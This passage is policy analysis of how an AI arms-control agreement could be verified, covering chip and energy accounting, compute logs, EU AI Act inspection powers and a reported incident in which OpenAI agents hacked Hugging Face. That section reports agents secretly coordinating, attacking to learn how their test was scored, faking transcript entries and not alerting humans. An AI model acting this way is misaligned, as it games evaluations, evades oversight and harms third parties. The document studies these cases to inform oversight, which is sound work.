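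By this standard both MIRI drafts are weak, because Article X relies on inspectors to be careful. The online draft at least has the agency keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may not "filter or withhold" anything from the United States and China, including inspection results. That might reassure the two countries about each other, but a third country would have to assume that anything inspectors reported would reach American and Chinese intelligence services. Blix's one-way rule for intelligence in Iraq would have protected such a country much better.

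### Washington and Shenzhen

Governments are far from adopting either proposal. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they created a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes terms from the White House fact sheet that cover the incident channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but none that mention verification.

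It was also unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to report, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Like the chemical treaty's clarification procedure, such a channel could let one government ask another about a suspicious event, but it would give no right to inspect if the answer was unconvincing.

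Trump did not want to show American systems to China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Daley expects reciprocal warning to fail in this situation because it offers little to a leader who thinks the lead will last.

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. Xi's public emphasis was different, as he called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Support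 for a UN role does not commit China to admitting inspectors.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Of the reported plans, this comes closest to verification, but officials can compare testing methods without showing each other a model or a data centre.

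Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so there is no agreed wording to check compliance against. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Having just restricted remote access, the US was unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into the buildings that housed the chips.

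## Gaps in chip inventories and energy accounts as grounds for inspection

A discrepancy in the records can raise suspicion without a spy or a whistleblower. Under Daley's proposal, the joint secretariat could request access if a country's reports of chip use did not match its chip inventory. Every government can check the figures, and nobody has to protect a source. But honest companies also lose paperwork, replace broken parts and misread meters, so an agreement needs a way to tell which discrepancies matter. The IAEA has long faced this problem with uranium and plutonium, and much of its method would work for chips.

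### How the IAEA balances the books

For each part of a nuclear plant, the operator keeps a running account of its nuclear material and periodically measures what is actually there. Inspectors check both and calculate the difference, which they call material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured material is rarely zero in a plant that processes powders or liquids, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives expected errors of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, and 25% at a waste store. Inspectors test whether the gap is larger than these errors can explain.

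Inspectors also need to know how large a gap would be dangerous. The agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The faster a state could turn the material into a weapon, the sooner inspectors need to notice a loss. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into a finished weapon component in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in used fuel.

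At a large plant, measurement error can hide a dangerous loss. Suppose a plant separates 800 kilograms of plutonium between two counts. An error of 1% is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. Here the agency would have to ignore any gap below about 13 kilograms, and a theft of 8 kilograms would raise an alarm only about a quarter of the time. This is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras.

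Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for* explains that when items can be counted, the amount unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Any other result indicates a problem to investigate, such as a bookkeeping mistake.

### 1,400 missing chips

The numbers in this and the following examples are illustrative. A data centre starts a quarter with 80,000 chips, receives 25,000 and retires 4,000. It should then have 101,000, but inspectors count 99,600, so 1,400 are missing.

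Whether that matters depends on what the missing chips could do. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice, together they would perform about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. How long they would need to complete a banned training run depends on where the agreement sets its limit.

| Limit on a training run | Time 1,400 chips need to reach it | Chips that could reach it in 90 days |
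|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 21 days | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 207 days | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 years | 32,000 |

The last column is a rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the gap is more than four times the size that would cause concern. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the highest limit in the table, 10^26 FLOP, as the emerging standard for extra regulatory scrutiny. If an agreement banned only runs above that level, a gap of 1,400 chips would be a minor bookkeeping problem.

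The result also depends on how fast each chip does useful work. Scher and colleagues assume a rate two and a half times the one in this example, which would cut the 21 days to about eight. Their draft also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, many of which anyone can download. The missing chips could reach that limit in about two days, and as few as 32 could reach it within a quarter. An inspectorate enforcing that limit could hardly dismiss a gap of more than a few dozen chips.

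An operator who diverted the chips would try to hide the gap. The IAEA lists several ways to conceal missing nuclear material, and most have an equivalent for chips.

The simplest way to hide missing chips is to overstate how many were removed. If the data centre claimed to have scrapped 5,400 chips instead of 4,000, its account would balance. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials had certified their destruction.

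An operator could also borrow chips from another site for the day of the count. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several plants at the same time or arriving at short notice on a random date. Serial numbers that nobody could alter would help with chips, since inspectors would notice the same number at two sites.

A third trick is to fill the empty slots with fake chips. Inspectors could catch this by switching on a random sample. If 1,400 of 101,000 chips were fake, testing 215 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Random sampling works far better here than it does for choosing rooms to inspect, because the fakes are numerous and each test is quick.

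### What a power meter can show

A count of declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones, but electricity use might, because every working chip draws power and needs cooling.

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips. Each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, and cooling and other overheads add 20%. The site should draw 168 megawatts. If the meter reads 190 megawatts, the extra 22 could run about 13,000 undeclared chips.

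However, the estimate of 168 megawatts is uncertain, and an error of 10% would be 17 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 chips. If errors of that size are typical, roughly one compliant site in ten would show a reading of 190 megawatts or more. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any excess below about 28 megawatts, which could power more than 16,000 chips. To detect 1,400 extra chips, they would need an estimate accurate to within about 1%.

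Wasil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without these numbers. They think that inspectors could reasonably estimate how much computation a site has done from its energy use, but that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Scher and colleagues do not rely on power monitoring for clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer.

Power readings are still useful, partly because they are less sensitive than most other evidence. A government can share a site's electricity bill with foreign inspectors without showing them any code. Readings can also expose a data centre disguised as something else. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to hide a very large cluster. But the 1,400 missing chips would need only about 2.4 megawatts, and far more buildings use that much power.

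### Accounting for computation

A company could use its declared chips for a banned training run without creating a gap in its chip inventory or energy account. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare the work the chips could have done with the work the company declared.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours (each being one chip working for one hour) are too few for a violation to have taken place.

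In 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for about 99.7% of its chips' time, which is very hard when jobs crash, restart and wait for one another. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 32% of the time, so the operator would need to account for only a little over two thirds. Accounting for chip time is therefore much better suited to an agreement with a high limit, or to small sites, where a banned run would use most of the available time.

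A company could record a banned run in the register as ordinary work for customers. Inspectors could test for this by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If a banned run of 10^24 FLOP made up 0.3% of the declared chip-hours, a random sample of about 930 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including part of it.

That sample is tiny, but rerunning it would still be hard. One chip's share of a large job may make little sense without the rest, and the inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could identify a job from outside measurements, such as its power use, if the operator were trying to fool them.

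An alternative is to make the banned work impractical. Chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips producing text for customers. Inspectors could therefore divide the site's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to visit to check the cables but would not have to see any code.

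Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips that the operator had reported as free. A chip that failed to answer in time might be working on an undeclared run, but a faulty chip or a slow network could also cause the delay. The method is attractive to companies with secrets because the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

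### Innocent explanations

Most gaps would probably have an innocent cause. If a country had 500 sites that each closed their accounts every quarter, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms a year even if no one cheated. That is five times as many as the challenge inspections that MIRI's drafts allow in one country.

Broken chips could explain much of the gap in the example. If 5% of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 would lose 1,250 in a quarter. Staff may have returned them to the manufacturer without updating the inventory. The manufacturer would then have their serial numbers, which inspectors could check without visiting the data centre again. Inspectors should also ask what happened to the chips afterwards, because a repair shop can supply working chips that are missing from every inventory.

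Resale is harder to follow. The owner could sell 1,400 chips in 88 lots of no more than 16, none large enough to need declaring under MIRI's draft. The owner would have to give 14 days' notice of each transfer and obtain approval, so the first sale should leave a record. But under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips, and the record might not show who owned the chips two sales later.

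Late deliveries can create a gap between two sites or two countries when neither has lost anything. The IAEA tries to match every reported shipment of nuclear material with a reported receipt, and each quarter it sends states a list of the international transfers it could not match. The list leaves out trivial amounts, which for plutonium means less than about 16 grams. Matching chip shipments with receipts in the same way would show whether the 1,400 chips disappeared inside the data centre or never arrived. If the manufacturer shipped 25,000 but the data centre received only 23,600, the inspectors should look at the haulage company first.

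Excess power use can also have innocent explanations. In the example, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the chips' consumption. If a heatwave raised that to 36%, the site would draw 190 megawatts with no extra chips. A change in workload could explain the whole excess too. Chips use less power while they wait for data, so switching to more demanding jobs might raise the average from 1.4 to 1.58 kilowatts per chip. Inspectors can check both possibilities against weather records, cooling logs and separate meters for the chips and the cooling system.

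Some of these explanations are easier for an operator to fake than others. A manufacturer's record of 1,400 returned chips is harder to fake because it comes from another company, often in another country, while a claim that the jobs became more demanding rests mainly on the operator's own logs. Inspectors should therefore give much more weight to an explanation that somebody else can confirm.

### Chips that were never on the books

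An account can reveal that a registered item has left a site, but not that an item was never registered. The IAEA's older system had the same weakness, as Baker's history of undeclared nuclear plants shows.

Smuggling has probably already put many chips out of reach of any future register. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. They give no source for the estimate, and its tenfold range shows how little outsiders know. But even the lower figure is about 300 times the number of chips needed to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a quarter. If only 1% of those 100,000 chips stayed hidden, they could complete such a run in a month, and even perfect accounts at every declared data centre would not reveal it.

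Owners of smuggled chips would have a particular reason not to declare them, since doing so would mean admitting a past offence. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips or offer subsidised electricity to owners who move them into monitored buildings. They also suggest buying broken chips cheaply so that nobody could repair them for use elsewhere.

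The paper proposes building the register from owners' reports and several years of sales records from chip makers and the companies that put chips into servers. Under its expected timetable, authorities would find every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day and every one above 1,000 by the tenth. Clusters of 100 would take 100 days, and the smallest two years. This timetable looks optimistic because, according to the paper, it is unclear how easily anyone could find a data centre with 1,000 chips, and a hidden cluster of 1,400 would be only slightly larger.

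New chips are easier to register because few companies can make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while every item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear goods has at least six. Inspectors could therefore record each chip as it left the factory. Belfield proposes starting with a unique identity number for each advanced chip and a central registry, then adding chain-of-custody records and random audits.

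This approach depends on every chip factory taking part. China has an emerging chip industry. MIRI's draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Without such a rule, a country could keep an accurate register of imported chips while training AI on chips it made itself.

Training runs spread over several small sites are a further problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. The 1,400 missing chips could in theory do the same from 88 sites, each with at most 16 chips, few enough to be exempt from declaration. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer than 21 days, though how much longer is uncertain. An inspector who found one of the sites would see only a small, legal computer room.

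Chips that reported their own location would reduce these problems. One method measures how quickly a chip replies to messages from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up. The rough location this gives could show that a chip had left the country, but would not reveal which building it was in.

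The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers, because another device could then impersonate the chip. Scher and colleagues also noted that existing chips lacked tracking firmware (the basic software built into a device) and that owners could refuse to install an update. They cited a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop tracking and similar controls that could withstand a state cheating in secret. By late 2025 they knew of no significant progress, so they thought development would still take the full two to five years. Weaker versions could be ready in months and might catch private smugglers. For now, a register meant to detect cheating by governments would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and paperwork.

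### Query, recount, visit, challenge

An inspectorate that treated every gap as a violation would soon overwork its staff and lose its members' patience. The IAEA distinguishes between a discrepancy, any inconsistency in the records, and an anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion. A large gap in the accounts or a refusal to admit inspectors can be an anomaly. Looking into the possible causes of a gap is part of a routine inspection, so inspectors can do it without accusing anyone.

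An AI agreement could follow the same order. The inspectorate would first ask the operator for the serial numbers of the 1,400 chips and any record of their failure, sale or delivery. It would compare the answer with the records of manufacturers, repairers and buyers. It would then do a recount and test randomly chosen chips, since the first count may simply have been wrong.

If the chips were still missing, inspectors would visit the places where the records suggested they had gone, such as a repair depot or a buyer's premises. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA a comparable right. The inspectorate would ask for a challenge inspection only if it still could not account for the chips or somebody refused to cooperate.

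The missing chips may be running throughout this sequence. MIRI's draft requires states to update their chip registers every 90 days. Chips that disappeared the day after an update might not be missed for almost three months, and by then they could have performed more than four times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^25, the inspectorate would still have almost four months to find the chips before they reached it. Quarterly updates are therefore reasonable for the higher limit but much too infrequent for the one MIRI proposes.

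More frequent reporting would help. At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator sends data to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, and inspectors arrive at random times to check the plant against its latest entries. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether inspectors will come. Data centres already track their chips by computer, so a daily inventory should take little extra work.

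Even then, the response would have to be fast. The chemical treaty's deadlines for answering a query and admitting a challenge inspection add up to 15 days. The missing chips would need 21 days to reach the limit, so only six would remain, with no time for a recount or a visit. If 14,000 chips were missing, they could reach the limit in two days, so the inspectorate should send its query and its inspectors together.

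Deciding where to inspect is also much easier for some gaps than for others. An unexplained power reading comes from a particular building, so inspectors know where to look. Missing chips could be anywhere, and a challenge inspection requires an address, which no chip inventory can provide. The IAEA had the same problem when North Korea's plutonium didn't match its declaration, until another government's satellite pictures showed the agency which sites to ask for.

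## Access to AI developers after an alarm: EU law and the 2026 Hugging Face incident

When an alarm concerns a known AI developer, inspectors know where to go, but they still have to get the developer to show them its models and records. Two examples from 2026 show how outsiders can get access without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators demand access and fine a company that refuses. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and outside researchers examined the records at OpenAI's invitation.

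### How one EU power leads to the next

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

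The Commission can use its mildest power without any suspicion. Article 91, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets it request the documents a developer must already keep and any other information it needs to check compliance.

The European Commission recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel can gather evidence before it votes by asking the Commission to request information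 from a developer.

The AI Office may also evaluate the model itself. Under Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, it may do so if the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert. The first ground resembles the IAEA's standard for a special inspection, since nobody has to allege a breach. The words "in particular" suggest that the second ground does not require an alert. The AI Office must consult a Board of member states, but the Board has no veto. The AI Office can therefore act on its own suspicion, without a red-light vote that could block the evaluation or a green-light vote to approve it.

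| Article | Power | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | No suspicion |
| 90 | Issue an alert | A majority of the panel, with reason to suspect a concrete risk or a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict or withdraw the model | For measures to reduce systemic risk, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
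| 101 | Fine the developer | An intentional or negligent breach, which can be a refusal of access |

Under Article 93, a developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a developer also risks a fine if it ignores a request for information or answers incompletely. A refusal is itself a breach, as it was in the IAEA's case against North Korea.

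### What the Commission may examine

The Act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the model weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

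This leaves far less room for shrouding than the chemical treaty does. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is reasonable, because a developer that saw the test questions could work out what the Commission suspected, or train the model to pass. But the logging rule is nearly the opposite of Daley's filterability, which would let the inspected party check what the inspectors had collected.

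EU law protects the developer mainly by limiting how the Commission uses the information. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. It may ask only for data it strictly needs, and must delete the data once it no longer needs them. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission only wanted to know whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, it might struggle to justify taking a copy of the weights.

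The Commission can appoint outside experts, and the developer can object to them but not veto them, whereas MIRI's drafts would require the host's approval. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months when judging the expert's independence. That could exclude some of the people who know the models best, much as the chemical treaty excludes inspectors from the accusing state. The Commission may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The regulation does not stop a member who voted for an alert from then evaluating the model, although a developer would have more reason to trust the result if different people voted on the alert and evaluated the model.

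Each decision under the regulation sets its own deadline, with no fixed timetable in hours, and a developer can ask for an extension. In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement. This could stop a sale quickly, but it would do little about a model that is already causing problems inside the laboratory.

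### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. In one set, the Commission asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data how they complied with copyright rules.

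The requests were probably binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt. Under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding.

The requests came weeks after serious incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used the powers for the first time but did not name the recipients (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

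Arab 48 reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not announced any breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December, there was no public sign of a qualified alert, an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine. The Commission seems so far to have relied on the one power that does not require suspicion.

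### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then asked for an outside review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July it agreed terms with the AI safety group Redwood Research and with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

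The three reviewers were Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices but invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

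The reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how their test was scored. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the reviewers found none that tried to alert a human.

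The evidence improved greatly between visits. According to Redwood Research's copy of the report, the reviewers started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. By the end they had about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. On their second visit, 15 of the 100 concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three to an agent. They described this gap in their draft, and OpenAI then gave them a much broader set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100, they traced 99 messages to a likely author. If the transcripts had covered the agents behind only 95% of the messages,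 the chance of a result that good would have been about 4%.

The test resembles the IAEA's matching of shipments with receipts, because comparing two records reveals what is missing from one of them. It is much better evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed everything over. However, both records came from OpenAI, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both.

### What the reviewers could not examine

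The reviewers could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too. The reviewers also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that a thorough investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The reviewers interviewed staff and eventually received nearly complete transcripts. They did not get access to the main model, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

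OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out earlier episodes during training and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

That last exclusion mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that an internal team had seen message-board activity in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders could not investigate why the warning had not reached those leaders.

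Some evidence was already lost because OpenAI had erased the earlier messages when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, before it understood the significance of the board. This resembles the loss of North Korea's reactor history, though there is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide anything. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring developers to copy their logs before repairing a system involved in an incident.

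The reviewers also found that the agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These entries all appeared to be small tests. Chemical and nuclear inspectors must consider whether the host has altered the evidence, but an AI inspector must also consider whether the AI has done so without the host's knowledge.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reviewers caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The arrangement was similar to the IAEA sending its samples to the inspected state's own laboratory. An inspectorate would be safer running another developer's model on machines it controls, at least to check a sample of the results.

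### Who could edit the report

OpenAI let the reviewers describe the scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, whereas their private report contained more than 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

The reviewers also changed the emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Their openness is reassuring, but readers cannot tell how much this concern changed the published version.

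A commenter on the report's post on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have, and suggested making it compulsory for incidents above a set level of severity. This seems right for the worst incidents, because a company has the strongest motive to limit a review when the findings could hurt it most.

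### Legal power and consent compared

| | Evaluation under EU law | Hugging Face review |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The AI Office | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | The Commission | OpenAI and the reviewers, with OpenAI choosing the dates |
| Access to the main model | Can include weights and everything staff can use | None |
| Who settles disputes over secrets | The Commission, after hearing the company | OpenAI |
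| Penalty for refusing | A fine | None |
| Results by early December 2026 | No known evaluation | A 91-page report |

Access by consent was faster than access under the Commission's powers. The reviewers were at work nine days after OpenAI had traced the attack, and they published their report on 26 August, two days after the Commission made its first requests. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, whose powers began only on 2 August. Consent also made it easier to speak to researchers who wanted to help, whereas staff might be more guarded when answering a regulator that could fine their employer.

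The Commission's legal powers are stronger in the areas where the review was weakest. It could ask for the main model, decide for itself which dates mattered, and reject a confidentiality claim after giving the company a chance to object.

However, the Act may not have covered the main model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but that is easier to argue for a model that eventually goes on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case for asking about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A law that depends on models being marketed could therefore miss a dangerous model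 that a company keeps for its own use, and an agreement meant to catch secret training runs would need a broader definition.

The two methods can also support each other. A company that expects a regulator to demand its records has more reason to invite reviewers first. The reviewers can preserve evidence and identify gaps in it, and the regulator can then use its powers to demand whatever the company held back.

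### Evaluators who are already inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a laboratory. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Because embedded evaluators are in place before anything has gone wrong, they are closer to routine inspectors than to a challenge inspection team.

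In the Hugging Face case, evaluators working at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board when the internal team did and could have asked what it meant, six weeks before the attack. They would also have known which logs existed, whereas the reviewers spent much of their six days working out what they had been given.

Those benefits depend on the terms of access. Evaluators who see only finished models would probably have missed the board, because the agents used it during training. Evaluators also need a way to report concerns that managers would rather keep quiet. If the company can edit their reports or end the arrangement at will, they may hesitate to raise the most damaging problems. Evaluators who work inside the same company for years can come to see its habits as normal, although rotating them would help.

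Permanent access would also expose far more unrelated work to evaluators than an investigation of one incident would. A company might accept that from a non-profit it trusts, but it would be much less willing to give officials from a rival country the same access.

### When the inspected party is a state

The Commission has power over companies because they want to sell in Europe. A government that runs its own AI programme may have no sales to lose and would not pay a foreign regulator's fine. The AI Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the work an arms control inspector would most want to see.

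A state would also have more to fear than a company from giving access. If OpenAI shares its weights with the Commission, it risks a leak to competitors, but it can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. A state that shared weights with international inspectors would risk a leak to a military rival, and no court could repair the damage. A company might also have to let a regulator switch off the logs of what inspectors did, but many governments would see this as a way to let inspectors spy.

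A private developer's government can also prevent it from giving access. If the US government forbade an American laboratory to show its weights to foreign officials, the laboratory could be fined in the EU for refusing access or prosecuted at home for granting it. The EU could keep the model off its market, but its officials would still not have examined it.

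## Which AI measures to reserve for cases of suspicion

The EU can demand a company's model weights because the company wants European customers and can appeal to a European court. Two rival governments would have to grant access far more sparingly. They could let inspectors routinely collect evidence that exposes little, and reserve more revealing measures for cases of suspicion.

To decide which measures to reserve for cases of suspicion, negotiators mainly need to know how much each one exposes. Technical reports list many candidate measures but sort them in other ways. Wasil and colleagues divide ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its approval and those that depend on rules about advanced chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) groups 28 measures by target, such as covert projects or declared chips, and ranks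 each group by informally weighing effectiveness against drawbacks, including lost privacy. Seven measures cover most of the range of exposure, from a recount of chips to direct access to the weights.

Past treaties suggest that the routine tier should be large. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other directly. The paper proposes that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspections largely to follow up anomalies and requests from member states.

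### Chip counts and job logs

A recount can show whether a declared site has the chips its owner claims. Recounts belong in the routine tier because they reveal little else to inspectors beyond the site's size and layout. But even a perfect count can't reveal undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, but this figure rests on a single analysis, and nobody has established the size of the smallest detectable facility.

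Inspectors can use job logs to settle a different allegation, that declared chips carried out a large undeclared run. The logs supply the figures for compute accounting, but the host writes them and can delete them. A deleted log may leave no trace for an inspector to find, unlike nerve agent, which may leave traces in a drain.

The host must therefore create tamper-evident records before any suspicion arises. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. Each night the data centre would send the inspectorate the fingerprint of that day's log. The inspectorate could collect these for years without learning what any job was. If a suspicion arose, the host would produce the logs for the relevant period and inspectors would check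 them against the fingerprints.

This can prove that a host deleted or altered a log, but it can't recover the contents. An agreement would have to specify how long hosts must keep their logs and treat a missing log as a refusal of access.

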